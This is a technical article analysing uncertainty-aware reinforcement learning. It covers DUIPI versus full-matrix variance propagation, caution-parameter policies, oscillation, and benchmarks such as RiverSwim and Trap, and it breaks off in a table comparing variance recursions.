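The user chooses the caution parameter ξ. The policy ignores uncertainty when ξ = 0, avoids uncertain actions when ξ is positive, and seeks them when ξ is negative, which is useful while one can still collect data. If the errors follow a known distribution, each ξ corresponds to a probability that the true value exceeds the lower value.

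Hans illustrates the choice with two actions. The first has an expected value of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.7, and the second has an expected value of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.9. At ξ = 1 their lower values are 3.3 and 3.6, so a cautious policy chooses the second action, which has a lower expected value but is less uncertain. The policy prefers the second action whenever ξ is above 0.625 and the first whenever it is below.

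### Why one correction at the end fails

Ordinary Q-values and their standard deviations apply to a controller that takes an action once and afterwards follows the policy with the highest expected value. The simplest procedure would be to run ordinary value iteration, compute the standard deviations, and then pick the action with the highest lower value in each state. If that action differs from the one with the highest expected value, the new policy takes it on every visit to the state, so the Q-values and standard deviations no longer describe what the controller does.

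Suppose an operator can sell a machine for an estimated 10, with a standard deviation of 2. Keeping it for another step earns an estimated 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and leaves the operator with the same choice at the next step. Let γ be 0.9 and ξ be 1. DUIPI's formulas give these figures:

| Plan | Estimated value | Standard deviation | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 10.0 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
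| Keep for one step, then sell | 9.9 | 1.87 | 8.03 |
| Keep forever | 9.0 | 1.15 | 7.85 |

Ordinary value iteration finds that selling is best. A correction at the end then compares 8.00 with 8.03 and changes the action to keeping the machine. The operator faces the same comparison at the next step and keeps the machine again, which gives the plan in the bottom row. That plan has a worse lower value than selling at once, and the 8.03 belongs to a plan that the operator never carries out. Hans and Udluft conclude that choosing a policy this way does not in general improve the lower value.

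The correction can yield the right actions but the wrong values for them. In Hans's three-state system, subtracting one standard deviation from the sampled values gives −4.07 for staying in the safe first state and −4.48 for leaving it, so the corrected policy rightly stays. But −4.07 is the lower value of staying once and then leaving, whereas the corrected policy keeps staying.

Hans also repeated the calculation with the cautious choice inside the iteration. Staying then has a value of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.56, which gives a lower value of 0.43. Leaving has a slightly higher value, 1.04, but a lower value of 0.32. Its standard deviation has fallen from 5.71 to 0.72 because the policy now returns to the first state instead of taking the poorly known action. The uncertainty of an action therefore depends on what the policy does afterwards. An operator who required a positive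 lower value before using the policy would have rejected it because of the earlier lower value of −4.07.

### Putting the choice inside the iteration

Schneegass and colleagues introduced the term "certain-optimal" in 2008 for a policy that maximises the performance one can guarantee with a chosen probability. Hans and Udluft also call it ξ-optimal. Formally, the policy should make $Z(s,a)$ as large as possible for all states and actions, subject to

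$$\Pr\big(Q^{\pi}_{\text{true}}(s,a)>Z(s,a)\big)>P(\xi)$$

where $P(\xi)$ is the chosen probability. The algorithms approximate *Z* by the lower value of the policy. On each pass they choose

$$\pi_m(s)=\arg\max_a\big[Q_m(s,a)-\xi\,\sigma Q_m(s,a)\big]$$

and then carry out the usual Bellman and variance updates for that policy. The penalty affects which action the policy takes, but it never enters the Q-values. If the iteration settles, *Q* is therefore the expected discounted reward of the chosen policy in the estimated model, and σQ is the propagated standard deviation of that same quantity. Hans and Udluft (2010), in *Uncertainty Propagation for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with subtracting the penalty from the Q-values themselves on every pass. The resulting numbers mix rewards with penalties, so one can no longer read off what the policy should earn.

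### Why deterministic policies can oscillate

In ordinary policy iteration, switching to an action with a higher Q-value never makes the policy worse, so the switching eventually stops. That guarantee doesn't hold when actions are chosen by their lower values. An action can have a higher lower value than the policy's current action, but lose that advantage as soon as the policy switches to it. Schneegass, Hans and Udluft describe two ways this happens.

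The policy can oscillate when an action's reward is correlated with the value of continuing. Suppose a single state has two actions, A and B, each with an estimated reward of 1 per step and a standard deviation of 0.5. The two errors are independent and γ is 0.9, so both actions have a Q-value of 10 under any policy. If the policy always takes A, the error in A's estimated reward recurs at every step, and the full-matrix method gives A a standard deviation of 5. Taking B once and then returning to A has a standard deviation of only √(0.5² + 4.5²), or 4.53. At ξ = 1 the lower values are 5 for A and 5.47 for B, so the policy switches to B. B's error then recurs at every step, which makes A's lower value the higher of the two, and the policy switches back.

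*Steigerung der Informationseffizienz im Reinforcement-Learning* (Schneegaß, 2008), a doctoral thesis on making reinforcement learning use data more efficiently, explains that in the general case, the reward of the action the policy already takes correlates more strongly with the value of the next state, which biases the comparison against that action. DUIPI avoids this bias because it ignores the covariance between Q-values and rewards. It gives both actions a standard deviation of 1.15, so there is no reason to switch, although 1.15 greatly understates the true uncertainty.

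DUIPI does suffer from the other kind of oscillation, which arises when a safer action is slightly worse and the policy repeats it. In the machine example, while the policy is to sell, keeping the machine for one step lowers the expected value by only 0.1, and the lower value of keeping exceeds that of selling. Once the policy is to keep the machine, that loss accumulates over all later steps. The estimated value falls towards 9, the lower value drops below 8, and selling looks better again. After the policy switches to selling, keeping again loses only 0.1. With one Bellman update per pass, DUIPI keeps the machine for fifteen passes, sells it for one, and repeats the cycle indefinitely. The full-matrix method can oscillate in this way too.

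### The 1/m update and the claim of convergence

The remedy that Schneegass and colleagues proposed is to let the policy choose at random and to change its probabilities by ever smaller steps. On pass *m*, the algorithm finds the action $a^*$ with the highest lower value in each state and moves probability to it:

$$\pi_m(a^*\mid s)=\pi_{m-1}(a^*\mid s)+d,\qquad d=\min\!\Big(\frac1m,\;1-\pi_{m-1}(a^*\mid s)\Big)$$

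The update multiplies the probabilities of the other actions by a common factor so that the total remains one. The published algorithms start with equal probabilities, but this has no lasting effect, because the first step can be as large as 1 and moves all the probability to a single action. The second pass can move up to half of the probability, and the third up to a third.

Schneegass and colleagues state that these steps guarantee that the policy can reach every possible mixture and that it converges. Hans and Udluft also state that the scheme is guaranteed to converge, and Schneegaß writes in his thesis that it converges by construction. None of these works proves convergence for the cautious iteration, and the 2008 convergence theorem does not cover it.

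The claim about reachability is correct, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the policy can always move as far as it needs to. But for the same reason, shrinking steps alone cannot ensure convergence. The steps between passes 1,000 and 2,718 add up to about 1, enough to take an action's probability from zero to one, and those between passes 2,718 and 7,389 add up to about 1 again, enough to take it back to zero. A policy could keep swinging like this forever, more and more slowly. Steps of 1/*m*² would force convergence, but those after the tenth pass add up to less than 0.1, so the policy could settle far from where it should be.

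With small steps, the policy changes less and less from pass to pass, while the Bellman updates keep shrinking the remaining error in the Q-values. After many passes, the Q-values and standard deviations therefore nearly match the current policy, even if that policy has not settled.

Small changes in the policy's probabilities don't show that it has converged, because after 1,000 passes no probability can change by more than 0.001 per pass. A better check is to compare lower values within each state. If the policy has settled, all the actions it uses in a state have practically the same lower value, and no unused action has a higher one.

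In both small examples the update converges, because putting too much probability on one action makes the other more attractive. In the example with two equally good actions, the full-matrix method ends with probability 1/2 on each.

### Why a cautious policy mixes actions

A cautious policy may need to choose actions at random, even though an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the example with two equally good actions, always taking A has a value of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. Choosing between A and B with equal probability at every step has the same value, but averaging two independent estimates reduces the standard deviation to 3.54. The lower value at ξ = 1 therefore rises from 5 to 6.46. Schneegaß compares this to diversification in finance, where an investor spreads money over several assets. The mixture protects against errors in the model, even if the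 rewards are not random.

For a single decision, the value of a mixture of actions is the average of the actions' values, but its standard deviation is at most the average of their standard deviations, and usually less. Mixing therefore reduces the penalty for uncertainty when ξ is positive and the bonus for uncertainty when ξ is negative, so Schneegass and colleagues expect deterministic policies when ξ is zero or negative.

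Their 2010 book chapter gives an example with two states, two actions and ten recorded transitions. Action 1 has the higher average recorded reward in both states (1.12 against 1.00 in state 1, and 0.5 against 0 in state 2), but each average rests on only two or three observations. They ran the full-matrix method on these transitions for several values of ξ. The middle columns show the probabilities of actions 1 and 2.

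| ξ | State 1 | State 2 | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1.429 |
| 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.421 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 1 / 0 | 0.202 |
| 1 | 0.61 / 0.39 | 0.78 / 0.22 | 0.106 |
| 2 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.60 / 0.40 | −0.161 |
| 4 | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.52 / 0.48 | −0.663 |

At ξ = 0 the policy always takes action 1, and 0.421 is its estimated value. As ξ grows, the policy starts to mix the two actions in state 1, where their recorded rewards are closer, and later in state 2. By ξ = 4 it chooses almost at random.

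The published figures are enough to calculate how much mixing raises the lower value. The algorithm also chose the ξ = 0 policy at ξ = −1 and ξ = −2, with lower values of 0.762 and 1.103, so that policy has a standard deviation of about 0.341. The gain from mixing is small at moderate caution (ξ = 1), where the ξ = 0 policy would have a lower value of 0.080, against 0.106 for the mixture. It is substantial at high caution (ξ = 4), where the ξ = 0 policy would have a lower value of −0.943, against −0.663 for the mixture.

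To check the result, Schneegass and colleagues drew many possible models from the prior, ran the policies on each, and weighted the outcomes by how likely each model was to produce the record. Of the policies compared, the fully random one was best at the 10th percentile of performance. A deterministic policy was best at the 90th percentile, though not the one for ξ = 0. The advantage of mixing in this example is therefore not an artifact of the linear approximation. The comparison is coarse, because the figure in the 2008 paper shows only nine policies, with three choices of probabilities for each state.

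Judging by the same table, the algorithm does not always find the policy with the best lower value. At ξ = −3, the policy for ξ = 0 would reach 0.421 + 3 · 0.341, or about 1.444, slightly more than the 1.429 of the policy that the algorithm chose. The update compares the lower values of individual actions while keeping the rest of the policy fixed, rather than comparing whole policies.

For the machine, the full-matrix method settles on keeping it a third of the time, with a lower value within 0.01 of the best mixture's. DUIPI settles on keeping it 98.8% of the time. DUIPI's own formulas give this policy a lower value of 8.02, compared with 8.92 for keeping the machine about three quarters of the time, although they exaggerate the benefit of mixing. The name "ξ-optimal" therefore describes the algorithm's aim, which even a run that has clearly converged may not achieve.

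### When ξ is too large

As ξ increases, the standard deviations come to dominate the choice of action. Hans and Udluft observed this on Wet-Chicken, the canoeing benchmark, where DUIPI did worse at high ξ when there were few observations. The data came from random paddling that always began at the top of the river, so most observations came from near the start, where the rewards are lowest. A very cautious policy therefore favored this area because its estimates there were the least uncertain.

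The harm this does depends on how the data was collected. Data from skilled operators contains mostly good actions, so a policy that favours familiar actions stays close to competent behaviour. In randomly collected data, how often an action was observed is unrelated to whether it is good.

Increasing ξ does not always bring the policy closer to one that is optimal in the worst case, although Hans and Udluft write that it does. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 0, and another gives an unknown reward, uniformly distributed between 5 and 15. The second action is better in the worst case, because its reward is at least 5. Its expected reward is 10, with a standard deviation of 2.9, so at ξ = 4 its lower value is −1.6 and the cautious policy chooses the certain 0. The standard deviation does not show where the range of possible rewards ends, so a large enough ξ can penalise an action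 for outcomes that cannot occur.

A suitable ξ also depends on the amount of data. With four times as many observations, the same ξ imposes about half the penalty. In an archery benchmark, Schneegass and colleagues found that average reward first rose and then fell as ξ increased, and that the best ξ tended to be higher for larger data sets. A ξ tuned on one data set may therefore make the policy too cautious or not cautious enough on another.

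### Actions that never occur in the data

In experiments by Scholl and colleagues, DUIPI with a Dirichlet prior sometimes chose actions that nobody had tried, though one would expect a cautious policy to avoid them. The researchers call this highly dangerous where safety matters.

The prior causes this because, without any observations, it makes the action equally likely to lead to every state, so the action appears to lead to an average state. Consider a system with 100 states and the prior that Hans and Udluft recommend, with two expected next states per action. Suppose that nearly all states have a well-known value of about 10, and that the estimated reward of an untried action defaults to zero with no uncertainty. The untried action then has a Q-value of 9. DUIPI gives it a standard deviation of about 5.2, so its lower value at ξ = 1 is 3.8. In a bad state where every recorded action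 has a lower value below 3.8, the policy picks the untried action. The full-matrix method would rate it even higher, because its calculation reflects how little the choice among equally good next states affects the value.

In a real plant, an action may be missing from the record because the operators knew it would cause damage. The prior does not account for this and represents missing data only as a lack of knowledge.

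Scholl and colleagues added a rule that sets an action's probability to zero in any state where the data contain no instance of it. They apply the rule "if possible", since the policy must still choose something in a state with no recorded actions. Engelen and colleagues do much the same by disabling unrecorded actions in the estimated model. In both cases, the restriction has to hold during the iteration, because otherwise the values of other actions would still depend on choices that the final policy cannot make.

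The rule adds to DUIPI a simple form of the policy restriction used by methods such as SPIBB. The restriction is weak because a single observation of an action is enough to allow it, and if that one outcome was lucky, the prior and ξ must still keep the action's lower value down. Even so, Scholl and colleagues report that the rule improved performance strongly. They used only the modified version in their comparisons, so their DUIPI scores do not apply to the algorithm as Hans and Udluft published it.

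## What the independence approximations leave out

DUIPI treats the errors in a Bellman update as independent of one another, which sets four kinds of covariance to zero:

| Covariance set to zero | Where it matters | DUIPI's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Between the values of different next states | Paths that split and meet again | Too small |
| Between the next state's value and the action's own estimated probabilities and rewards | Returns to the same state | Too small |
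| Between the transition probabilities of one action | Any action with several outcomes | Usually too large |
| Between the Q-values of different actions in one state | Policies that mix actions | Too small |

Hans discusses only the covariance between state-action pairs that lead to the same next state. In 2009, Hans and Udluft mentioned that DUIPI ignores the covariance between Q-values and rewards, but they saw this as an advantage because it removes one cause of oscillation. They did not discuss how ignoring this covariance changes the standard deviation.

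The small calculations below are illustrations based on the published formulas, not results from the literature. In each, the correct standard deviation is the one the first-order rule gives when it includes every covariance, so the comparison leaves out the errors of the linear approximation itself.

### Next states that share a future

Suppose an action in state A leads to B or C with probability ½ each, and both B and C lead to D. These transition probabilities are known exactly, none of the transitions gives a reward, and γ is 0.9. D has an estimated value of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so B and C each have an estimated value of 9 with a standard deviation of 1.8.

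If D is really worth 12, then B and C are both worth 1.8 more than their estimates. They share a single error, and averaging over them does not reduce it. The value of the action in A is 8.1, and its standard deviation is 0.9 · 1.8 = 1.62. DUIPI treats the two errors as independent and gets

$$0.9\sqrt{0.5^2\cdot 1.8^2+0.5^2\cdot 1.8^2}=1.15$$

When a path splits into two equally likely branches that later meet, DUIPI's standard deviation is too small by a factor of √2. With *n* equally likely branches the factor is √*n*, so sixteen branches would reduce the standard deviation to a quarter of its correct size. The factors multiply when paths split and meet repeatedly. After ten splits into two, DUIPI's standard deviation is 1/32 of its correct size.

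This error can change which action the policy chooses. Suppose a second action in A also reaches D in two steps, but by a single certain route. Its value and correct standard deviation are the same as the branching route's, but DUIPI gets the standard deviation right only for the certain route. At ξ = 1, DUIPI gives the certain route an uncertainty-adjusted value of 6.48 and the branching route 6.95. A cautious policy would therefore take the branching route even if its expected value were up to 0.47 lower, although branching offers no protection against an error in D's value.

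Independence is the right assumption when the errors are separate. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a chain of *H* states with independently estimated rewards. Adding the standard deviations along the chain overstates the uncertainty of the total by a factor of √*H*, whereas adding the variances, as DUIPI does, gives the correct figure. The paper's own recursion weights the variance of each next state by its probability instead of the squared probability, and would give the correct 1.62 for state A.

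### Returning to the same state

When an action can leave the system in the same state, the same estimates affect the result again at the next step. A reward estimate that is too high then raises both the immediate reward and, if the state doesn't change, the value of the next state.

Let an action leave the state unchanged with a known probability *p*, and let its expected reward have a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$. The correct standard deviation of its value and DUIPI's version are

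$$\frac{\sigma_r}{1-\gamma p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2p^2}}$$

so DUIPI's figure is too small by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\gamma p}{1-\gamma p}}$$

With γ = 0.95, the factor is 1.91 for *p* = 0.6. It rises to 6.2 for *p* = 1, because the action then yields the same reward forever. The factor also grows with γ, so the problem is worst in tasks with long horizons.

The same factor applies to uncertainty that comes from a later state. Suppose the system stays in its current state with probability 0.6 and otherwise moves to a state whose value is uncertain. Both possible next states share that uncertainty, because the current state's value depends on the later one's. In the correct calculation, 88% of the later state's standard deviation carries over to the current state, but in DUIPI only 46% does. Over five such states in a row, the correct share is 54% and DUIPI's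 is 2%, about 25 times too small.

This can change a cautious decision. Suppose the state at the far end of the five has an estimated value of 100 and a standard deviation of 80. At the near end, an operator can either set out for that state or take a certain 40. Setting out has an estimated value of 54 and a correct standard deviation of 43, so at ξ = 1 its lower value is 11 and the operator should take the 40. DUIPI gives a standard deviation of 1.7 and a lower value of 52, so its policy is to set out.

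Longer loops have a similar effect. If a process is certain to return to the same state every *L* steps, $\gamma^L$ replaces γ*p* in the formula. A ten-step production cycle at γ = 0.95 gives a factor of 2.0. Such loops are common because many control tasks run continuously and keep returning to the same few operating conditions.

### Probabilities that sum to one

The covariances between one action's transition probabilities are negative because the probabilities sum to one. Leaving out these covariances usually makes DUIPI's standard deviation too large.

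For an action with two possible outcomes, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the reward plus the discounted next value for each. With relative frequencies from *N* observations, DUIPI's transition variance and the correct one are

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)}{N-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{p(1-p)\,(x_1-x_2)^2}{N-1}$$

The correct variance depends only on the difference between the outcomes, whereas DUIPI's depends on how far each outcome is from zero.

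In the earlier example, an action with 20 recorded uses had a Q-value of 6.75 and a standard deviation of 1.21. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and changes no comparison between policies. The values of the two outcomes rise from 9 and 0 to 19 and 10. Their difference is still 9, so the correct transition variance remains 0.80. However, DUIPI's transition variance rises from 0.80 to 4.55, and its standard deviation for the Q-value rises from 1.21 to 2.28.

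Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change DUIPI's cautious policy, though it would not change the policy from ordinary value iteration in such a task. If all values are large and positive, DUIPI penalises actions with random outcomes more than actions with a single outcome, even when the randomness is harmless. If the two outcomes have opposite signs, DUIPI instead understates the uncertainty. For outcomes worth +10 and −10, its transition standard deviation is too small by a factor of √2, the largest understatement possible with two outcomes.

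DUIPI gave the untried action in the 100-state example a standard deviation as large as 5.2 because it treated the errors in the hundred probabilities as independent. The large standard deviation gave some protection against the untried action, but only by accident. If the user had subtracted 1 from every reward, a typical state would have been worth about 0, and the same action would have had a standard deviation of almost 0.

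Overstated transition uncertainty can offset understated uncertainty from later states. In the example of state A, whose action leads to B or C, the transition probabilities might instead come from 20 observations, ten for each outcome. The correct standard deviation is still 1.62 because B and C are equally good. DUIPI gives 1.74, which is slightly too high. With 200 observations in the same proportions, it gives 1.22, which is too low. The two errors cancel at 26 observations. The user therefore cannot tell from the formula alone whether DUIPI overstates or understates this action's uncertainty.

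The transition term could be corrected without the full matrix, because the matrix *B* in the closed form already contains the correct term for each state-action pair. With a Dirichlet prior, its divisor is $\alpha_0+1$ instead of *N* − 1. Computing it takes two sums over the next states, so computing time grows at the same rate as in DUIPI.

### Mixed actions

For a stochastic policy, DUIPI's squared weights are correct if the errors in the Q-values are independent. But actions in the same state often lead to the same next states. Their errors are then correlated, and averaging over the actions does little to reduce the uncertainty.

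The extreme case is two buttons that do the same thing. Both lead to a state worth 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and γ is 0.9, so each button has a Q-value of 9 and a standard deviation of 1.8. Choosing between them at random cannot reduce that uncertainty, but DUIPI gives the mixture a standard deviation of 1.27. With *n* such buttons, the standard deviation would be too small by a factor of √*n*.

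Even actions with separate rewards share errors if the system comes back to the same state, as in the earlier example of one state with two equally good actions:

| Policy | Correct standard deviation | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 5.00 | 1.15 |
| Both with equal probability | 3.54 | 0.46 |

Mixing reduces the correct standard deviation by a factor of 1.4, but it reduces DUIPI's estimate by a factor of 2.5. DUIPI understates the uncertainty of both policies, especially the mixture.

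When the policy mixes actions in a state, the squared weights make the variance passed on from that state too small, so actions that lead to it look safer than they are. The weights do not directly make the algorithm mix, because it compares the lower values of single actions. They also affect comparisons with the behaviour policy. Operators rarely act the same way every time, and if they divide their choices equally among four actions with the same consequences, DUIPI halves the standard deviation at every step. A comparison of lower values then favours the operators' policy over a deterministic one with the same true uncertainty.

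The pseudocode in Hans's thesis uses the same unsquared weights as the 2010 book chapter. These weights are wrong for independent errors but give the correct answer for the identical buttons. They never understate the variance of a mixture, because the variance of an average is at most the average of the variances.

For independent state-action pairs, none of the omitted covariances between Q-values can be negative. The closed form for the full-matrix method multiplies the error variances of single updates by expected discounted numbers of visits, all of which are zero or positive. Intuitively, if an action's value is underestimated, every estimate that depends on it is also too low.

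Dropping these covariances can therefore only reduce the variance. With a corrected transition term, DUIPI's standard deviation for a given policy would never exceed that of the full-matrix method. The correction alone may not help a cautious user, because it removes the one error that tends to make DUIPI too cautious and leaves all the errors that make it not cautious enough.

### RiverSwim and Trap

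The clearest experimental evidence comes from two exploration benchmarks that Hans and Udluft used in 2010. In both, the controller starts without data, learns as it acts and recomputes its policy after every step. The caution parameter ξ is negative, so uncertainty makes an action more attractive. The score is the total reward over 5,000 steps, with γ = 0.95.

In the six-state chain RiverSwim, a swimmer starts near the left end and can swim left with the current, which always works, or right against it. In the four middle states, an attempt to swim right succeeds with probability 0.3, leaves the swimmer in place with probability 0.6 and ends one state further left with probability 0.1. Swimming left at the left end gives a reward of 5. Swimming right at the right end gives a reward of 10,000 with probability 0.3, and otherwise the current carries the swimmer back. The best policy always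 swims right, which would collect a total reward of about 3.3 million over 5,000 steps once the swimmer is under way, compared with 25,000 for staying at the left end.

Trap is a maze with 18 states and four actions. The controller earns 1 for each flag it picks up and delivers, and loses 10 if it enters the trap. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and sideways otherwise.

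The comparison included two established exploration methods. R-Max gives the highest possible value to any action tried too few times, and MBIE-EB adds a bonus inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. Schneegass and colleagues report that the full-matrix scores are averages over 50 runs and the others over 1,000. Each method used the best parameters the researchers found for it.

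| Method | RiverSwim, millions | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| R-Max | 3.02 ± 0.03 | 469 ± 3 |
| MBIE-EB | 3.13 ± 0.03 | 558 ± 3 |
| Full-matrix method | 2.59 ± 0.08 | 521 ± 20 |
| DUIPI | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 554 ± 10 |

On RiverSwim, DUIPI earned less than a quarter of the full-matrix method's reward. Hans and Udluft explain that many state-action pairs there lead to the same next states, so their values are strongly correlated. DUIPI therefore underestimates the uncertainty and does not propagate it from the right end of the river to the left. If the swimmer has not found the large reward after a few tries, the policy pursues the small one, even though the values at the right end remain very uncertain.

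The published transition probabilities allow a rough check. Suppose the policy always swims right and only the expected reward at the right end is uncertain, with a standard deviation of *b*. With all covariances included, the value of the leftmost state has a standard deviation of 2.0*b*. DUIPI gives 0.006*b*, about 340 times too small. Staying in place accounts for a factor of about 40, and drifting back and returning accounts for the rest. A state that leads both to itself and to its neighbour is a clear case of the correlation Hans and Udluft describe, though they do not single out self-loops.

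Taking the small reward forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100. Until the agent finds the large reward, swimming right has an estimated value of zero, so only the bonus for uncertainty can make it attractive. At the full-matrix method's best setting, ξ = −1, the bonus exceeds 100 if *b* is above 49. At DUIPI's best setting, ξ = −2, *b* must be above 8,400, although the true expected reward at the right end is only 3,000 per step. This simplified calculation leaves out the uncertainty of the transition probabilities, but it shows why doubling ξ did not help enough.

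DUIPI's average of 0.62 million could mean that the agent found the large reward in about one run in five and stayed near the left end in the rest, but this can't be confirmed from the published averages. DUIPI-QM, a variant that adds the uncertainty bonus to the Q-values themselves, reached 3.16 million with the same diagonal variances.

On Trap, DUIPI's average is 33 higher than the full-matrix method's, but the combined standard error is about 22, so the difference may be due to chance. Hans and Udluft explain DUIPI's better performance on this benchmark by weaker correlations between state-action pairs. They expect the full-matrix method to be the best in general and attribute its results to peculiarities of the two benchmarks. Neither benchmark supports that expectation, since MBIE-EB had a higher average than the full-matrix method on both.

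### From exploration to caution

The variance formulas do not depend on the sign of ξ, so for the same policy and data, DUIPI makes the same error in the standard deviation whether the user wants to explore or to be careful. When it understates the uncertainty of a distant region, the bonus is too small to lead an exploring controller there, and in offline learning the penalty is too small to keep the policy away, as in the example of the certain 40.

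The RiverSwim scores do not carry over to offline policies. The RiverSwim agent lost reward because it stopped exploring too early and never collected the data that would have corrected its mistake. An offline policy has a fixed data set, and its loss depends on whether the poorly known region is bad. If the region is as good as its estimate, a policy that ignores the uncertainty loses nothing. The RiverSwim result therefore shows that DUIPI can fail to account for distant uncertainty, but not how much reward a cautious policy would lose as a result.

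DUIPI and the full-matrix method have been compared directly at positive ξ on the canoeing benchmark with 100 states. Both improved on ordinary value iteration, but Hans and Udluft acknowledge that some of DUIPI's results were worse than those of the full-matrix method.

A larger ξ can fully compensate for DUIPI's understated standard deviations only if they are all understated by the same factor. In the RiverSwim calculation, the factor is about 340 at the left end and about 5 at the right, so a ξ large enough to correct the leftmost value would penalise the rightmost one 66 times too heavily. Tuning ξ can improve the average result, as it did in the experiments, but it cannot restore the correct ranking of actions in every state.

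Underestimating the standard deviation also reduces the probability that the true value exceeds the lower value. With normally distributed errors and ξ = 2, this probability is 97.7% if the standard deviation is correct, but only 85% if it is too small by the factor of 1.91 for a single self-loop.

### Do the correlations fade in larger problems?

Hans and Udluft justified the diagonal approximation in 2009 by stating that the correlations are small in many reinforcement learning problems, because different state-action pairs are, on average, unlikely to lead to the same next state. Scholl and colleagues later wrote that the correlations matter less in MDPs with more states and actions, and gave this as their reason for using DUIPI instead of the full-matrix method in their tests.

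Their evidence comes from the two benchmarks above. The covariances made a difference in RiverSwim, which has six states and two actions, but not in Trap, which has 18 states and four actions. Two problems cannot establish a trend, and these two differ in more than size, since moves mostly succeed in Trap and usually fail in RiverSwim.

This difference in randomness alone could explain much of the result. If all the possible next states share one error, DUIPI multiplies that error by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. This factor is √(0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²), or 0.90, for a move in Trap and √(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.68, for swimming right in the middle of the river. Over five steps, DUIPI's error estimate would be too small by a factor of 1.7 in Trap and 7 in RiverSwim. DUIPI could therefore work better on a six-state problem with reliable moves than on an 18-state problem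 with unreliable ones.

There are systems in which size does help. Imagine *n* states in which every step leads to each state with the same known probability, while the expected rewards have independent errors of equal size. The table shows how many times too small DUIPI's standard deviation is:

| States | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.6 | 37 |
| 18 | 4.7 | 23 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

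All the values share the error in the average reward. That error shrinks as the number of states grows, but it accumulates over the horizon. DUIPI's error becomes negligible only when the number of states is much larger than 1/(1 − γ)², which is 400 for γ = 0.95 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. When *n* is large, state-action pairs in this system share little probability of reaching any particular next state, as Hans and Udluft require. Yet with 100 states and γ = 0.99, DUIPI is still wrong by a factor of ten, because the correlation depends on all later steps, not only the next one.

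In other systems, the error grows with size. Adding six middle states to RiverSwim would raise the factor at the left end from about 340 to about 54,000, because the uncertainty has to pass through more states and DUIPI loses more than half of the correct amount at each one.

Many physical systems are more like the river than the fully mixed example, because their state changes gradually and the possible next states are neighbours with similar futures. Engineers often define the states by dividing continuous measurements into a grid. A finer grid has more states, but it spreads each random transition over more cells with nearly the same future. If it doubles the number of equally likely next cells, DUIPI understates the uncertainty at each step by a further factor of √2. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to whether the diagonal approximation is safe.

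A better check is to compute the full covariance once, with the closed form, for the policy DUIPI has already produced. Comparing the resulting standard deviations with DUIPI's shows in which states DUIPI's are too small and by how much, but not whether correct ones would have led to a different policy.

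## Variance recursions that bound the uncertainty from above

DUIPI can produce standard deviations that are hundreds of times too small because it squares the transition probabilities when it combines the variances of the next states. O'Donoghue and colleagues weight the variances by the unsquared probabilities in a recursion they call the uncertainty Bellman equation. Solving it takes about as long as running DUIPI, and under certain assumptions the solution is never below the true variance.

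### The uncertainty Bellman equation

The derivation starts from a prior over possible models. The data turn this into a posterior, a distribution over the transition probabilities and expected rewards. Each model drawn from the posterior gives a fixed policy its own Q-values, and the aim is to bound the variance of those Q-values. Unlike Hans's sampling method, the recursion doesn't need to draw any models:

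$$u(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\gamma^2\sum_{s',a'}\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,u(s',a')$$

$$\nu(s,a)=\mathrm{Var}\big(R(s,a)\big)+Q_{\max}^2\sum_{s'}\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)\big)}{\bar P(s'\mid s,a)}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the posterior mean of the transition probability, and $Q_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the absolute Q-value in any possible model. The local term ν contains the uncertainty about the action itself, and the sum contains the uncertainty carried back from later states. The original theorem covers a finite number of steps without discounting. Discounting adds the factor γ².

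In the proof, a Q-value is a reward plus a sum of products, each a transition probability times the value that follows. O'Donoghue and colleagues treat the sum as a weighted average with weights $\bar P\pi$ and apply Jensen's inequality, by which the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. This step replaces $\bar P^2$ with $\bar P$. They then split the variance of each product into a part due to the probability and a part due to the later value, and replace the squared value with $Q_{\max}^2$.

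The split is valid only if errors in an action's own estimates are independent of errors in the values that follow. They are independent if we assume that the controller never revisits a state within an episode and that estimation errors for different states are independent. O'Donoghue and colleagues list the first assumption, along with bounded rewards, but use the second only inside the proof. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2019) states the second explicitly.

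### Weighting by P instead of P²

For known transition probabilities, the inherited term relies on the inequality

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\Big)\;\le\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s')\big)$$

which holds whatever the correlations between the next states' values. The two sides are equal when all the next states share one error, as in the earlier example where B and C both lead to D. If B and C had separate errors of the same size, the P-weighted standard deviation would be too large by √2.

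With *n* equally likely next states, the P-weighted standard deviation can be too large by a factor of up to √*n*, and DUIPI's can be too small by the same factor. A cautious user will usually prefer the overestimate, though it penalises actions with many independent outcomes too heavily. The P-weighted recursion also leaves the policy's probabilities unsquared, so mixing two actions that do the same thing no longer appears to reduce the uncertainty.

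This example uses the self-loop from the previous section, where the system stays in its state with probability 0.6 and γ is 0.95. The later state's value has a standard deviation of 1. The last column applies to the earlier example of the operator who can take a certain 40 or try for an uncertain 100 by passing through five such states.

| Calculation | Standard deviation, one state | Five states in a row | Lower value of setting out |
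|---|---|---|---|
| All covariances | 0.884 | 0.54 | 11 |
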